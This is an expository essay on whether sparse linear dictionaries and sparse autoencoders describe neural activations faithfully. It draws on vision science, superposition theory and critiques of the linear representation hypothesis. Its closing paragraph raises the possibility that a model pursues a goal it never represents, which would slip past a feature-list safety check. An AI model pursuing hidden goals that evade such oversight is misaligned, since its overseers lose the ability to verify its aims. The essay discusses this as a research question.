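# Are linear dictionaries an adequate approximation? Sparse coding in vision science and in neural network interpretability

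## What a linear dictionary is, and the ways it can be wrong

A linear dictionary is a fixed set of vectors whose weighted sums approximate a body of data. Each vector is called an atom, and its weight for a given data point is its coefficient. In the 1990s, vision scientists fitted such dictionaries to photographs of natural scenes to try to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond as they do. They later moved on to hierarchical and deep models. More recently, researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks) have fitted the same kind of dictionary to the internal states of networks, many of them since 2023. Researchers in both fields agree that brains and neural networks compute nonlinearly, but they disagree about whether a description made of weighted sums comes close enough. The answer depends a good deal on what "close enough" means.

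### The model

In symbols, a linear dictionary with $M$ atoms describes a data point $x$ as

$$x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_M d_M + e$$

The atoms $d_1, \dots, d_M$ are the same for every data point, but each data point has its own coefficients $z_1, \dots, z_M$, which make up its code. The last term, $e$, is the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the weighted sum does not reproduce. Sparse coding means learning a dictionary under the further restriction that nearly all the coefficients are zero for any given data point.

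For images, $x$ is the list of pixel brightnesses in a small patch. The vision scientists Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest and learned 192 atoms. Their procedure alternates between two steps. With the atoms held still, it finds for each patch the coefficients that minimise

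$$\lVert x - \textstyle\sum_i z_i d_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \textstyle\sum_i S(z_i)$$

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in the coefficients through a function $S$, such as the absolute value, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Then, with the coefficients held fixed, the procedure adjusts each atom slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches. After about 400,000 patches, the atoms had become small, oriented, edge-like patterns, and the squared error was 10% of the variance of the images. In a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) explain that they chose a linear model because "simple cells", the neurons at the first stage of the visual cortex that they wanted to explain, respond fairly linearly; they did not argue that images themselves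 form by addition.

For neural networks, $x$ is an activation, the vector of numbers at one layer for one position in the input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) collected 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model. Each activation had 512 numbers, one for each artificial neuron, and the dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 atoms. Their equation is the one above, apart from a constant offset.

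The reason for using 131,072 atoms to describe 512 neurons is a hypothesis called superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network gives each feature (a property of the input that the network represents and may use, such as the text being in Korean) one of these nearly perpendicular directions, it can store more features than it has dimensions. Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of every other feature present, but this interference stays small as long as only a few features are present at a time.

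Superposition would explain why some neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If features are directions that do not line up with the neurons, each neuron will respond a little to many unrelated features, and a good dictionary should recover the directions. But the same researchers also found neurons with mixed meanings in networks they had trained so that superposition was impossible. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that mixed neurons alone do not establish.

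### Only the decoder is linear

The dictionary equation maps coefficients to data, and this direction, called decoding, is linear. Doubling every coefficient doubles the output, and decoding the sum of two codes gives the sum of their two data points. Finding the sparsest code for a data point is not linear, as an example with two dimensions and three atoms shows.

Suppose the atoms are $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the third atom length one like the others. The sparsest code for the point $(1,0)$ is $(1,0,0)$, which uses only the first atom, and the sparsest code for $(0,1)$ is $(0,1,0)$, which uses only the second. The two points add up to $(1,1)$, and their codes add up to $(1,1,0)$, which decodes correctly to $(1,1)$. But the third atom alone also reproduces $(1,1)$, with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. This code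 has one nonzero coefficient instead of two, and the sum of its absolute values is also smaller (1.41 against 2). So the sparsest code for the sum of the points is $(0,0,1.41)$, which differs from the sum of their codes and has no active atom in common with it.

To put names to the atoms, suppose the first stands for "green", the second for "square" and the third for "green square". An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, contrasts these two ways of representing an object, by separate features for colour and shape or by one feature for the pair. A dictionary that contains both kinds of atom will, under pressure for sparsity, use the pair atom for a green square and leave "green" at zero. Anyone who watches the "green" atom to find green things will miss the green squares. Overlap between atoms is what makes this happen. Olshausen and Field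 (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, made the point about their own model: sparsifying recruits only the atoms that a given input needs, and so the map from input to code departs from linearity. They thought this might even account for some weak nonlinearities in real simple cells. (The third atom in the example stands at 45 degrees to each of the other two, which is much closer than superposition requires, so the effect is larger here than it would be if all the atoms were nearly perpendicular.)

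Classical sparse coding runs a separate optimisation to find the code for each data point. This is slow for billions of activations, so interpretability researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a small network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes all the coefficients in one step. For each atom, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder is the linear dictionary. Training adjusts both together to keep the reconstruction error and the total activity low.

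One step is not always enough. In the three-atom example, take any point $(a,b)$ with no negative coordinate and write $m$ for the smaller of the two. The cheapest exact code is $(a-m,\ b-m,\ \sqrt{2}\,m)$. An encoder of the SAE kind can match it on the three points above by computing $\max(0, a-b)$, $\max(0, b-a)$ and $\sqrt{2}\max(0, a+b-1)$. On other points it goes wrong:

| Data point | Cheapest exact code | One-step encoder's code | That code decodes to |
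|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1.41) | (0, 0, 1.41) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 2) | (0, 0, 2.83) | (0, 0, 4.24) | (3, 3) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.71) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Changing the weights would not fix this. The third coefficient has to follow the smaller of two numbers, which is a concave function of them, and a single weighted sum with a cut-off at zero is always convex. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves more generally that when activations have fewer dimensions than the sparse codes behind them, no one-step encoder can recover every code. This is a worst-case result, and under suitable assumptions about the data such an encoder can still get most codes right. Encoders with several steps can come close to the optimum.

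Bricken and colleagues knew that the SAE was a weak method but preferred it for two reasons. It works on very large datasets, which they thought necessary for a model trained on varied text. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot access. The SAE's one-step encoder resembles the network's own layers, so the network can plausibly access any feature the encoder finds.

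Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often conflate. The first, linear representation, is that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature can also be read off the activation with a weighted sum. With $m$ features in total and $k$ of them present at once, nonlinear decoding needs on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions, whereas linear decoding needs at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$. For a million features with 100 present at once, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, get about 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and about 20,000 for linear decoding. A typical language model has an activation width of 4,096. These estimates set the unknown constants in both formulas to one, so they are useful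 for little more than showing the size of the gap. Still, the gap is large enough that a network could satisfy the dictionary equation perfectly while many of its features could not be recovered by any linear readout.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A linear dictionary suits a network if the network's features are directions that add up, which is roughly the linear representation hypothesis. The idea goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that early language models assigned to words. In some of these, the vector for "queen" was close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed vector for the change from male to female. The evidence was less consistent than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, reached 75% on one test of such analogies but fell below 30% on a larger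 one. The survey also counts 447 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

One formal version, from *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026), requires that an activation be approximately a weighted sum of unit-length atoms, with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients. The atoms must far outnumber the dimensions, and no two may overlap by more than a small amount. These conditions add superposition to the dictionary equation. They apply to one activation at a time and do not specify how many of a network's features they cover.

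*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, that all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the evidence for the weak form considerable but the strong form much more speculative, because confirming that many features are directions doesn't show what the rest of the network is doing. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, since a claim about some features survives any number of failures. They would prefer that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and dataset each time. How the feature is defined can matter a lot. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but the same kind of classifier reached 99% when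 researchers used it to distinguish "my pieces" from "your pieces".

Neither form says quite what "linear" means. Chris Olah, who leads much of this work at Anthropic, tried to pin it down in July 2024, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The company's earlier definition, he wrote, had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He proposed to keep the word "linear" for the mathematical claim, which comes down to two conditions:

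- Composition is addition. The vector for several features together is the sum of their separate vectors.
- Intensity is scaling. A stronger presence of a feature gives the same vector, only longer.

Neither condition requires a feature to be one-dimensional. A feature could occupy a whole plane, with different angles standing for different values, and still satisfy both. But length would express how strongly the feature is present, so only the angle could express which value it has. Olah considered the mathematical property much more fundamental than one-dimensionality. He expected most interpretability work to adapt with little change if some features turn out to be multidimensional, but thought it would be "back to the drawing board" if features do not add, with even the meaning of a network's weights in question again. He did not expect these definitions to last.

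He also considered requiring that a linear function can read off a feature's intensity with little noise, but left this third condition out for the time being. Barez and colleagues include it, defining the hypothesis so that projecting an activation onto a feature's direction approximately measures the feature's strength. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "linearity": that a linear classifier can separate the values of a concept, that the concept has a consistent direction, and that the whole representation breaks up into a sum. A linear classifier can succeed where no consistent direction exists, so two papers can reach opposite conclusions about "linearity" in the same network without contradicting each other.

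### Four kinds of departure

Critics have collected quite a few cases that do not fit the simplest picture, in which each feature is one direction and features combine by addition. These cases fall into four kinds, and they differ in how serious a problem they are for a linear dictionary.

Some features need several dimensions but still combine by addition. The days of the week are the standard example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found them arranged around a circle in language models. A single direction can't represent a circle, so the feature needs a plane. A multidimensional feature like this can meet both of Olah's conditions, and a few atoms can span the plane, but the atoms are harder to interpret because no single one represents the day of the week. It can also be hard to tell whether the days form one multidimensional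 feature or seven one-dimensional features that lie close together. Olah suggested looking for continuity, for instance whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Other features lie on manifolds, which here means that the values of one concept lie on a curved, low-dimensional shape. The weekday circle is an example, so the two kinds of feature overlap, but curvature causes a different problem from extra dimensions. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, several language models place the numbers they use in two-digit addition along a spiral. A few atoms could span the space the spiral runs through, but they would also span the empty space around it, and their coefficients would not show that the data lie on a thin curve. Alternatively, a dictionary can tile the spiral with many atoms that are each active on a short stretch. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept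 Manifolds?* (2026) compares such atoms to neurons that each respond to one range of a quantity, so that only the whole population covers all its values. Either way, the reconstruction may be excellent, but the list of atoms does not include the curve.

In the third kind, the parts do not add. Where two branches cross in a photograph, the nearer one hides the farther one, so the brightness at the crossing is not the sum of the two, as *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke, 2013) illustrates. This breaks Olah's first condition. The second breaks when a vector's length affects which thing it represents. In some recurrent networks (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time), the vectors for different positions in the sequence form nested shells, so a longer vector means a different position, not more of the same one. A dictionary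 can always handle a failure of addition with an extra atom for each combination that causes one, much as $d_3$ covers the combination of $d_1$ and $d_2$. But a thousand parts make almost half a million pairs, and a dictionary with an atom for each pair is closer to a catalogue of cases than to a set of parts.

The last kind concerns computation between layers, which even a perfect dictionary does not describe. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, which is one reason to expect sums at any point in the network. But that output is a nonlinear function of what the layer receives. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, a+b-1)$, where features $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. A dictionary fitted before the unit can describe $a$ and $b$ without error, and one fitted after it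 can do the same for the output, but neither describes how the output depends on $a$ and $b$. That requires a description of the unit's computation.

### Four standards of adequacy

Whether any of this makes linear dictionaries inadequate depends on what they are meant to do, and people in the debate want them to do at least four different things.

The weakest requirement is that the dictionary reproduce the data. Olshausen and Field's 10% figure measures this. It is easy to compute but does little to identify a particular dictionary, because many others can do equally well. For example, any two vectors in a plane that do not lie along the same line can be combined to reproduce every point in the plane exactly. More generally, Barin-Pacela and colleagues state that multiplying the dictionary by any invertible matrix and the coefficients by its inverse leaves the reconstructed data unchanged.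 Requiring the coefficients to be sparse reduces the number of possible dictionaries. Under some theorems, only one dictionary fits sufficiently sparse and varied data, apart from trivial relabellings, but these theorems assume that the data are sparse sums, which is the point in dispute for a network.

A second standard is that the dictionary preserve the network's behaviour. Researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and measure how much worse its predictions get. They can get much worse even when the reconstruction error is small. Suppose an activation is $(10,\ 0.1)$ and the next layer uses only the second number. The reconstruction $(10,\ 0)$ loses only about 0.01% of the squared length, but it removes all the information that the next layer uses. A large error can also leave the predictions unchanged if it falls in directions that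 no later layer uses. Vision science had no easy equivalent of this test, since researchers cannot readily replace the activity in an animal's cortex with a reconstruction and see whether the animal still recognises a face.

A much more demanding standard is that the atoms be the system's own units, the things it actually computes with. Olshausen and Field could compare their atoms with recordings from real cells. The atoms covered on average 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, compared with about 1.5 for the cells, and were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2. Olshausen and Field judged these values reasonably similar. Artificial networks have no independent list of units to compare with. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side, but leaned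 towards thinking that features have some existence beyond any one model, because similar features turned up in different models.

A dictionary can also be judged by how useful it is for a task, such as detecting a particular feature while a model runs, or changing what the model does by altering a coefficient. The dictionary should then be compared with other methods for the same task. If someone already has labelled examples of the feature, a linear classifier trained on them may do better than the dictionary, but this would show little about whether the dictionary's atoms are the right ones. Conversely, an atom that only roughly matches a concept may be good enough to search by.

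Much of the disagreement comes from treating a result on one of these standards as a result on another. If altering a single coefficient changes a model's output in the expected way, the atom is useful and perhaps points in a direction the network uses, but other directions might have worked too. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but the network may well represent refusal in other ways too. Conversely, a circle of weekdays refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction, but it doesn't show that a dictionary reconstructs the circle badly or that the dictionary's atoms would fail as a monitor. Barez and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings and not a universal law. Smith, who doubts the strong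 form of the hypothesis, could accept this conclusion because it concerns how well a method works, while his doubt is about what the network's features are.

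## The case that linear dictionaries are a workable approximation

Most people who defend linear dictionaries don't claim that every feature is a direction. Their case comes in pieces, from researchers who care about different parts of it, but the pieces fit together as one argument:

- Transformers pass information between layers by adding vectors, and their layers read it with dot products, so training should favour features that add.
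- If few features are present at a time, a network can store far more of them than it has dimensions and still read each one with little noise.
- Features that need several dimensions do little harm, provided that they still combine by addition.
- If activations really are sparse sums, a dictionary fitted to enough of them can recover the atoms behind them.
- A dictionary that gets some things wrong can still teach researchers a lot about a network.

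A sparse linear dictionary is therefore a reasonable way to describe activations. When one fails, it makes sense to look for a better dictionary before giving up on the approach.

### Why training should favour addition

Researchers call the running total in a transformer the residual stream, because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. If $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes, then

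$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

and the final activation is the starting vector plus one contribution from every layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the justification for splitting a model's output into linear parts.

Reading also starts with a linear step. A unit in a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with its own weight vector $w$. If the activation is a weighted sum of atoms, the unit receives (leaving out the reconstruction error)

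$$w \cdot x = z_1\,(w \cdot d_1) + z_2\,(w \cdot d_2) + \dots$$

In a linear dictionary, a feature with direction $d_i$ changes the input to a unit with weights $w$ by $w \cdot d_i$ times the feature's strength, whatever other features are present. Any later unit can therefore detect the feature in a single step, whereas a feature stored nonlinearly would first need extra computation. This suggests that training would settle on the linear format, though Lee and colleagues call this explanation largely speculative.

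*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) tries to turn this intuition into a theorem. It assumes that layers add their outputs and that the same weights apply at every position in the text. It also assumes that two parts of the network are linear maps, namely the part of attention that copies information between positions and the final step that turns an activation into a score for each possible next word. Under these assumptions, a feature that passes through the linear parts must occupy the same subspace in every context. A subspace can have several dimensions, so the theorem doesn't imply one direction per feature, but the paper argues separately that training favours few dimensions.

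There is more theory about a language model's last layer. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* distinguishes three findings that researchers have called "linear": a concept can correspond to a constant difference between vectors (king to queen, man to woman), a linear classifier can predict it, or adding a "steering vector" can change it and nothing else. These findings don't necessarily occur together. But the talk derives the classifier and the steering vector from the constant difference, using the fact that a language model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For all three to coincide fully, we must also measure angles so that independent concepts are perpendicular, which the ordinary dot product generally fails to do. This theory covers only the last layer, but Lee and colleagues report that experiments consistently find stronger linear structure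 in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested addition directly in a vision model. They added the model's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, then compared the sum with its vector for a picture of both. The two matched closely, as they did for photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. Over ten such examples, the sum resembled the vector for the combined picture significantly more than the vectors for the separate pictures resembled each other. The same test on raw pixels found no such effect, so a network can produce vectors that roughly add even when the images themselves do not. However, the test is small, and it compares only the directions of vectors, not their lengths, so a network that averaged its objects instead of adding them would also have passed.

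The architectural argument has several gaps. The running total is a sum of layer outputs, but those outputs need not be sums of features. Each unit applies a nonlinearity after its dot product, so several layers together can extract information that a single dot product cannot. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoding, which would let them use features too densely packed for an SAE's encoder to read.

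Most transformers also rescale the activation to a fixed length before a layer reads it. Vompa notes that this leaves the ratio of signal to interference unchanged. But it makes each feature's effect depend on how many others are present. With twice as many equally strong features, each reading shrinks by about 29%. Even if the argument holds, it leaves open which directions matter. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give the same computation.

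### How much noise superposition adds

The price of storing more features than dimensions is interference, and for random directions it is easy to calculate. Write $d$, without a subscript, for the number of dimensions. Suppose that $k$ features are present, each with strength 1, and that their atoms are independent random directions of length 1. Reading feature $i$ with its own atom gives

$$d_i \cdot x = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} d_i \cdot d_j$$

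where the sum runs over the other $k-1$ features present. Choose the axes so that $d_i$ lies along the first one. Then $d_i \cdot d_j$ is just the first coordinate of $d_j$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $d_j$ add up to 1, and a random direction favours none of them, so each square is $1/d$ on average. The coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is zero and its variance is $1/d$. Variances of independent terms add, which gives the noise a standard deviation of

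$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{d}}$$

With 50 features present in 4,096 dimensions, this is $\sqrt{49/4096} = 7/64$, or about 0.11, against a signal of 1.

The total number of stored features doesn't appear in the formula and matters only because more features mean more chances of a mistake. Suppose a feature is counted as present whenever its reading exceeds 0.5. Noise must reach about 4.5 standard deviations to push an absent feature over that threshold, which happens about three times in a million if the noise is roughly normal. A network with a million stored features would therefore produce about three false alarms per activation alongside the 50 real features, and would miss one of the 50 only about once in 8,000 activations. Those are few errors for so many stored features, but the error rate depends heavily on sparsity. With 400 features present, the noise rises to 0.31 and the false alarms to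 about 55,000.

The strength of the features also matters. In Vompa's version of the calculation, the variance of the noise is the sum of the squared strengths of the other features, divided by $d$. A feature present at strength 0.1 among 49 others at full strength would be smaller than the noise. Real features are unlikely to have random directions. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together and may point in similar directions. Usually both are present and the overlap helps, but it interferes with reading "Christmas in July".

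### How many features fit

Several theorems from 2026 quantify this tradeoff. Garg and colleagues, whose lower bound for linear reading grows nearly with the square of $k$, also proved an upper bound: on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store $m$ features so that a dot product reads each of them to within a fixed error. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their construction chooses directions whose overlaps are all smaller than the permitted error divided by $k$, so the total error stays within the limit even if every overlap has the same sign. They also proved that adding an adjustable threshold and a nonlinearity, such as a cut-off at zero, to the readout doesn't lower the required number of dimensions much, at least for features that are either present or absent.

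This guarantee covers every possible set of $k$ features. Vompa requires only that, when the directions are random, the readings are correct with high probability for any one set fixed in advance. On the order of $k \log m$ dimensions are then enough. The two results are compatible. Overlaps between random directions have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the worst case, all $k$ overlaps have the same sign and add up to $k/\sqrt{d}$, so keeping the total small takes a $d$ proportional to $k^2$. Typically they partly cancel and the total is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which can be kept small with a $d$ proportional to $k$.

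A network also has to compute with its features. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider units that each detect whether both features in a pair are present, with one unit for every possible pair. Each unit reads two atoms, so its score without noise is 0, 1 or 2, and its threshold has to lie between 1 and 2. They prove that the width needed is between 2 and 16 times $k \log m$ when $m$ is vastly larger than $k$. The multiple depends on whether the threshold is well chosen and on whether all outputs must probably be right or, more strictly, the expected number of errors must go to zero.

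For a million features with 50 present at full strength, and a permitted error of 0.5, the formulas give roughly these widths:

| Result | What has to come out right | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (their construction) | every feature, for every set of 50 | 550,000 |
| Vompa | every feature, for a given set, 99% of the time | 7,600 |
| Li and colleagues | every pair detector, for random sets | 9,300 to 14,200 |

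The proofs work at the first two widths, but smaller widths might also be enough. The third figure comes from formulas that are exact only as the numbers of features grow without limit. For comparison, Vompa's formula would allow about 26 simultaneous features in 4,096 dimensions. According to the theory, then, real models could hold a million features in superposition, but only for typical inputs and only if few features are present at once. The number of features present in a real activation is unknown.

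What the theorems establish is room for the features, and a network may not make use of it. Li and colleagues count only the width of the stored vector, and a million features have about half a trillion pairs, each of which would need a unit of its own. Garg and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about reading: the next layer has only as many dot products as it has neurons, so it must be doing something other than extracting features one by one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review a result by Adler and Shavit on computing new features. A network of fixed depth and precision that can produce any chosen list of such pair features can handle a number of them that grows roughly with the square of its width, far short of the exponential number it could store. (A network built for one particular list may manage with less width.)

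### Features with several dimensions

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah doesn't worry much about multidimensional features because each value of such a feature still behaves like an ordinary direction. If weekdays lie on a circle, for example, lengthening or shortening the vector for Tuesday only changes how strongly it represents Tuesday. A researcher who already knows they are looking for Tuesday can search for that direction with a linear classifier, or add it to an activation, just as they would with a one-dimensional feature. Most of the evidence for linear representation comes from experiments of this kind, so multidimensional features don't undermine that evidence.

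The effect on later units is also simple. If an angle $\theta$ on the circle represents the day, a unit receives $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$, so two numbers, $a$ and $b$, describe its response to all seven days, compared with one number for a one-dimensional feature.

If features don't add, the vector that "square" contributes may change when "green" is also present. The effect of "square" on a unit is then no longer a fixed $w \cdot d_i$, and one cannot say what a weight does to a feature without listing the other features present. This is why Olah worried much more about a failure of addition than about extra dimensions, which he thought might even make the work easier.

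Olah also noted that a circle contains infinitely many rays, so a dictionary with a finite number of atoms can include only an arbitrary selection of them. He added that nearby points on a manifold are nearly parallel, which makes them hard to tell apart, and that a network may bend the manifold through additional dimensions to separate them. He warned that what looks like noise around a clean circle may therefore be essential to its geometry. Training a dictionary on squared error does little to preserve such small components.

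The more serious question is whether features add. Plain addition cannot represent which features belong to the same object. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a blue triangle and a red square. Adding the vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same total as for a blue square and a red triangle. A network that can tell the two scenes apart must represent something more than these four vectors, perhaps a separate feature for each pairing, and a dictionary would then need extra atoms for all the pairings.

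### When a dictionary can be identified

Klindt and colleagues argue that if activations are sparse sums of features, researchers can recover those features. They draw on compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. The estimate that nonlinear decoding needs on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions comes from this theory, but it assumes that the decoder already knows the atoms. Interpretability researchers don't, so they also have to learn the atoms by sparse coding. Klindt and colleagues rely on a 2015 result by Hillar and Sommer for the claim that sparse coding can recover the true features, up to their order and scale.

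The conditions are demanding, and spreading the atoms out is not enough to meet them. Shi and colleagues show this with three directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others. Three directions in a plane can't be farther apart, but these add up to zero. An activation with all three features equally present is therefore identical to an empty one, and no decoder can distinguish the two.

The theory is also incomplete. Klindt and colleagues expect activations to be linear in the underlying features because of a theorem about networks trained to classify. If the data arise in a certain way and training reaches the best possible solution, the network's representation is a linear function of the variables that generated the data. But they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover superposition, because it assumes as many dimensions as variables. The guarantees for sparse coding also don't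 automatically apply to SAEs. Shi and colleagues cite one proof that an SAE variant recovers the true features under a particular model of activations, and another analysis in which SAEs do so only when the features are extremely sparse.

Some of these failures come from the SAE's one-step encoder rather than the linear dictionary, and ought to be fixable. Vompa compared a standard SAE with one whose encoder picks atoms one at a time, subtracting each from the activation before choosing the next. Both decode linearly and use up to 32 atoms per activation. In a 4-billion-parameter language model, replacing activations with the standard SAE's reconstructions raised the model's prediction error by 0.100, while using the step-by-step version's raised it by 0.041. A different iterative encoder gave almost no improvement with 4 steps and made things worse with 8 or 16, so more computation doesn't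 reliably help.

Since real networks come with no list of true features, Klindt and colleagues propose interpretability as a substitute measure, on the assumption that true features make more sense to people than mixtures of them do. Some older evidence suggests that sparse codes do better on this measure. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) asked people to spot the odd word out in a group, and found that accuracy rose from 57% for ordinary word vectors to 71% for sparse versions. Murphy and colleagues (2012) had reported a rise from 46% to 92% with a related method. Both studies used vectors for single words, not activations of modern language models, and people may easily understand an atom that the network doesn't use.

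Even a correct method might miss most of the features. Olah noted that an SAE trained on Claude had 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections there. He estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. Many would occur so rarely in the training data that researchers might never isolate them without much more efficient methods.

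### The modest and the ambitious version

Olah ended his discussion of linearity by saying that "imperfect theories and frames can still be productive", and that it may be a long time before anyone knows the right way to think about these things. Garriga-Alonso, writing as agarriga in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, takes a similar view of SAEs. Researchers were very excited about them in 2023 and 2024, but by the time he wrote, people were telling him that SAEs don't work, which he calls an overcorrection. He thinks SAEs "kind of work now". Many of their atoms make no sense, but a good portion do, and many simple properties, such as whether a word starts with A, each have an atom that predicts them. He adds that SAEs haven't helped at all in his own research.

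He concedes that SAEs explain only about 80% of the variance of activations. (Such percentages are hard to compare. In Vompa's experiments, a standard SAE explained 70% in a vision model and 99.9% in the language model, yet still made the language model's predictions worse.) He answers that researchers can keep track of the missing part by treating the reconstruction error as one more component of the activation. They can then check whether that component plays a part when they trace how the model arrives at a particular output. If it does, they know that their explanation is incomplete; otherwise, the dictionary has captured what matters for that output.

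This section defends the modest claim that a sparse linear dictionary describes many features well enough to be useful. A more ambitious claim is that the atoms are the units the network itself computes with, a view that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg develop as an "atomic theory". The six levels of claim about a feature listed by Shi and colleagues help show how far apart these two claims are. The modest claim requires that an activation contain information about the feature and that a specified kind of reader can extract it. For some purposes, it also requires that the reconstruction preserve the model's behaviour, or that changing the feature alter that behaviour in the expected way. The ambitious claim requires that the dictionary identify the network's own directions, and that an account based on those directions predict the network's behaviour in situations that weren't used to build the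 account.

The arguments from architecture and capacity show that both versions are possible, but not that either is true of a trained network. Only the recovery theory could justify concluding that a good dictionary is the right one, and it assumes that activations are sparse sums.

Garriga-Alonso thinks that finding the concepts a language model uses is the only way to fully understand it, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. But he isn't committed to linear dictionaries. He suggests that SAEs might start working properly once researchers replace the linear picture with another, such as one in which features are points lying between a set of extreme examples.

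## The case that linear dictionaries misdescribe the computation

Critics of linear dictionaries mostly accept that the dictionaries reconstruct activations well and that many of the atoms are interpretable, but they doubt that the atoms explain how a network computes its output from its input. Some think that no atoms exist for parts of the computation. Others think that a dictionary can be full of sensible-looking atoms that the network doesn't use.

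### Abilities with no variable behind them

Smith was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind when he wrote his 2024 essay criticizing the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. He objects partly because researchers who search for directions will collect examples that fit the linear picture, and may then assume that these examples are typical. The best answer is that the superposition hypothesis predicted that something like an SAE should find interpretable directions, and SAEs then did. Smith considers this very good science, but he thinks it supports only the weak form.

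He also takes a positive reason to expect exceptions from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can represent a rule explicitly, with an internal variable that stands for it, or tacitly, by behaving in accordance with it. A chess player who wants to make a legal knight move probably has a mental picture of the board, but still has to work out the move on that picture, which is nearly the original problem. If every step meant consulting another explicit representation, the process would never end, so at some point the system must act correctly without consulting one. In a starker case, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep favoured it, and then there may be no variable anywhere that holds the reasons for the choice.

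However, AlphaZero's search runs in ordinary program code outside its neural network, and Smith himself would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. If a language model's tacit skill at making legal knight moves comes from a patchwork of heuristics, each heuristic still reads some vectors and writes others. A dictionary might describe those vectors well even though no atom represents the rule.

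The argument is a stronger objection to a safety plan that Anthropic researchers had discussed, which is to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. Bacteria behave as if they were trying to spread their genes, without representing that aim anywhere. If a model likewise pursued a goal without representing it, a complete list of its features wouldn't include the goal.

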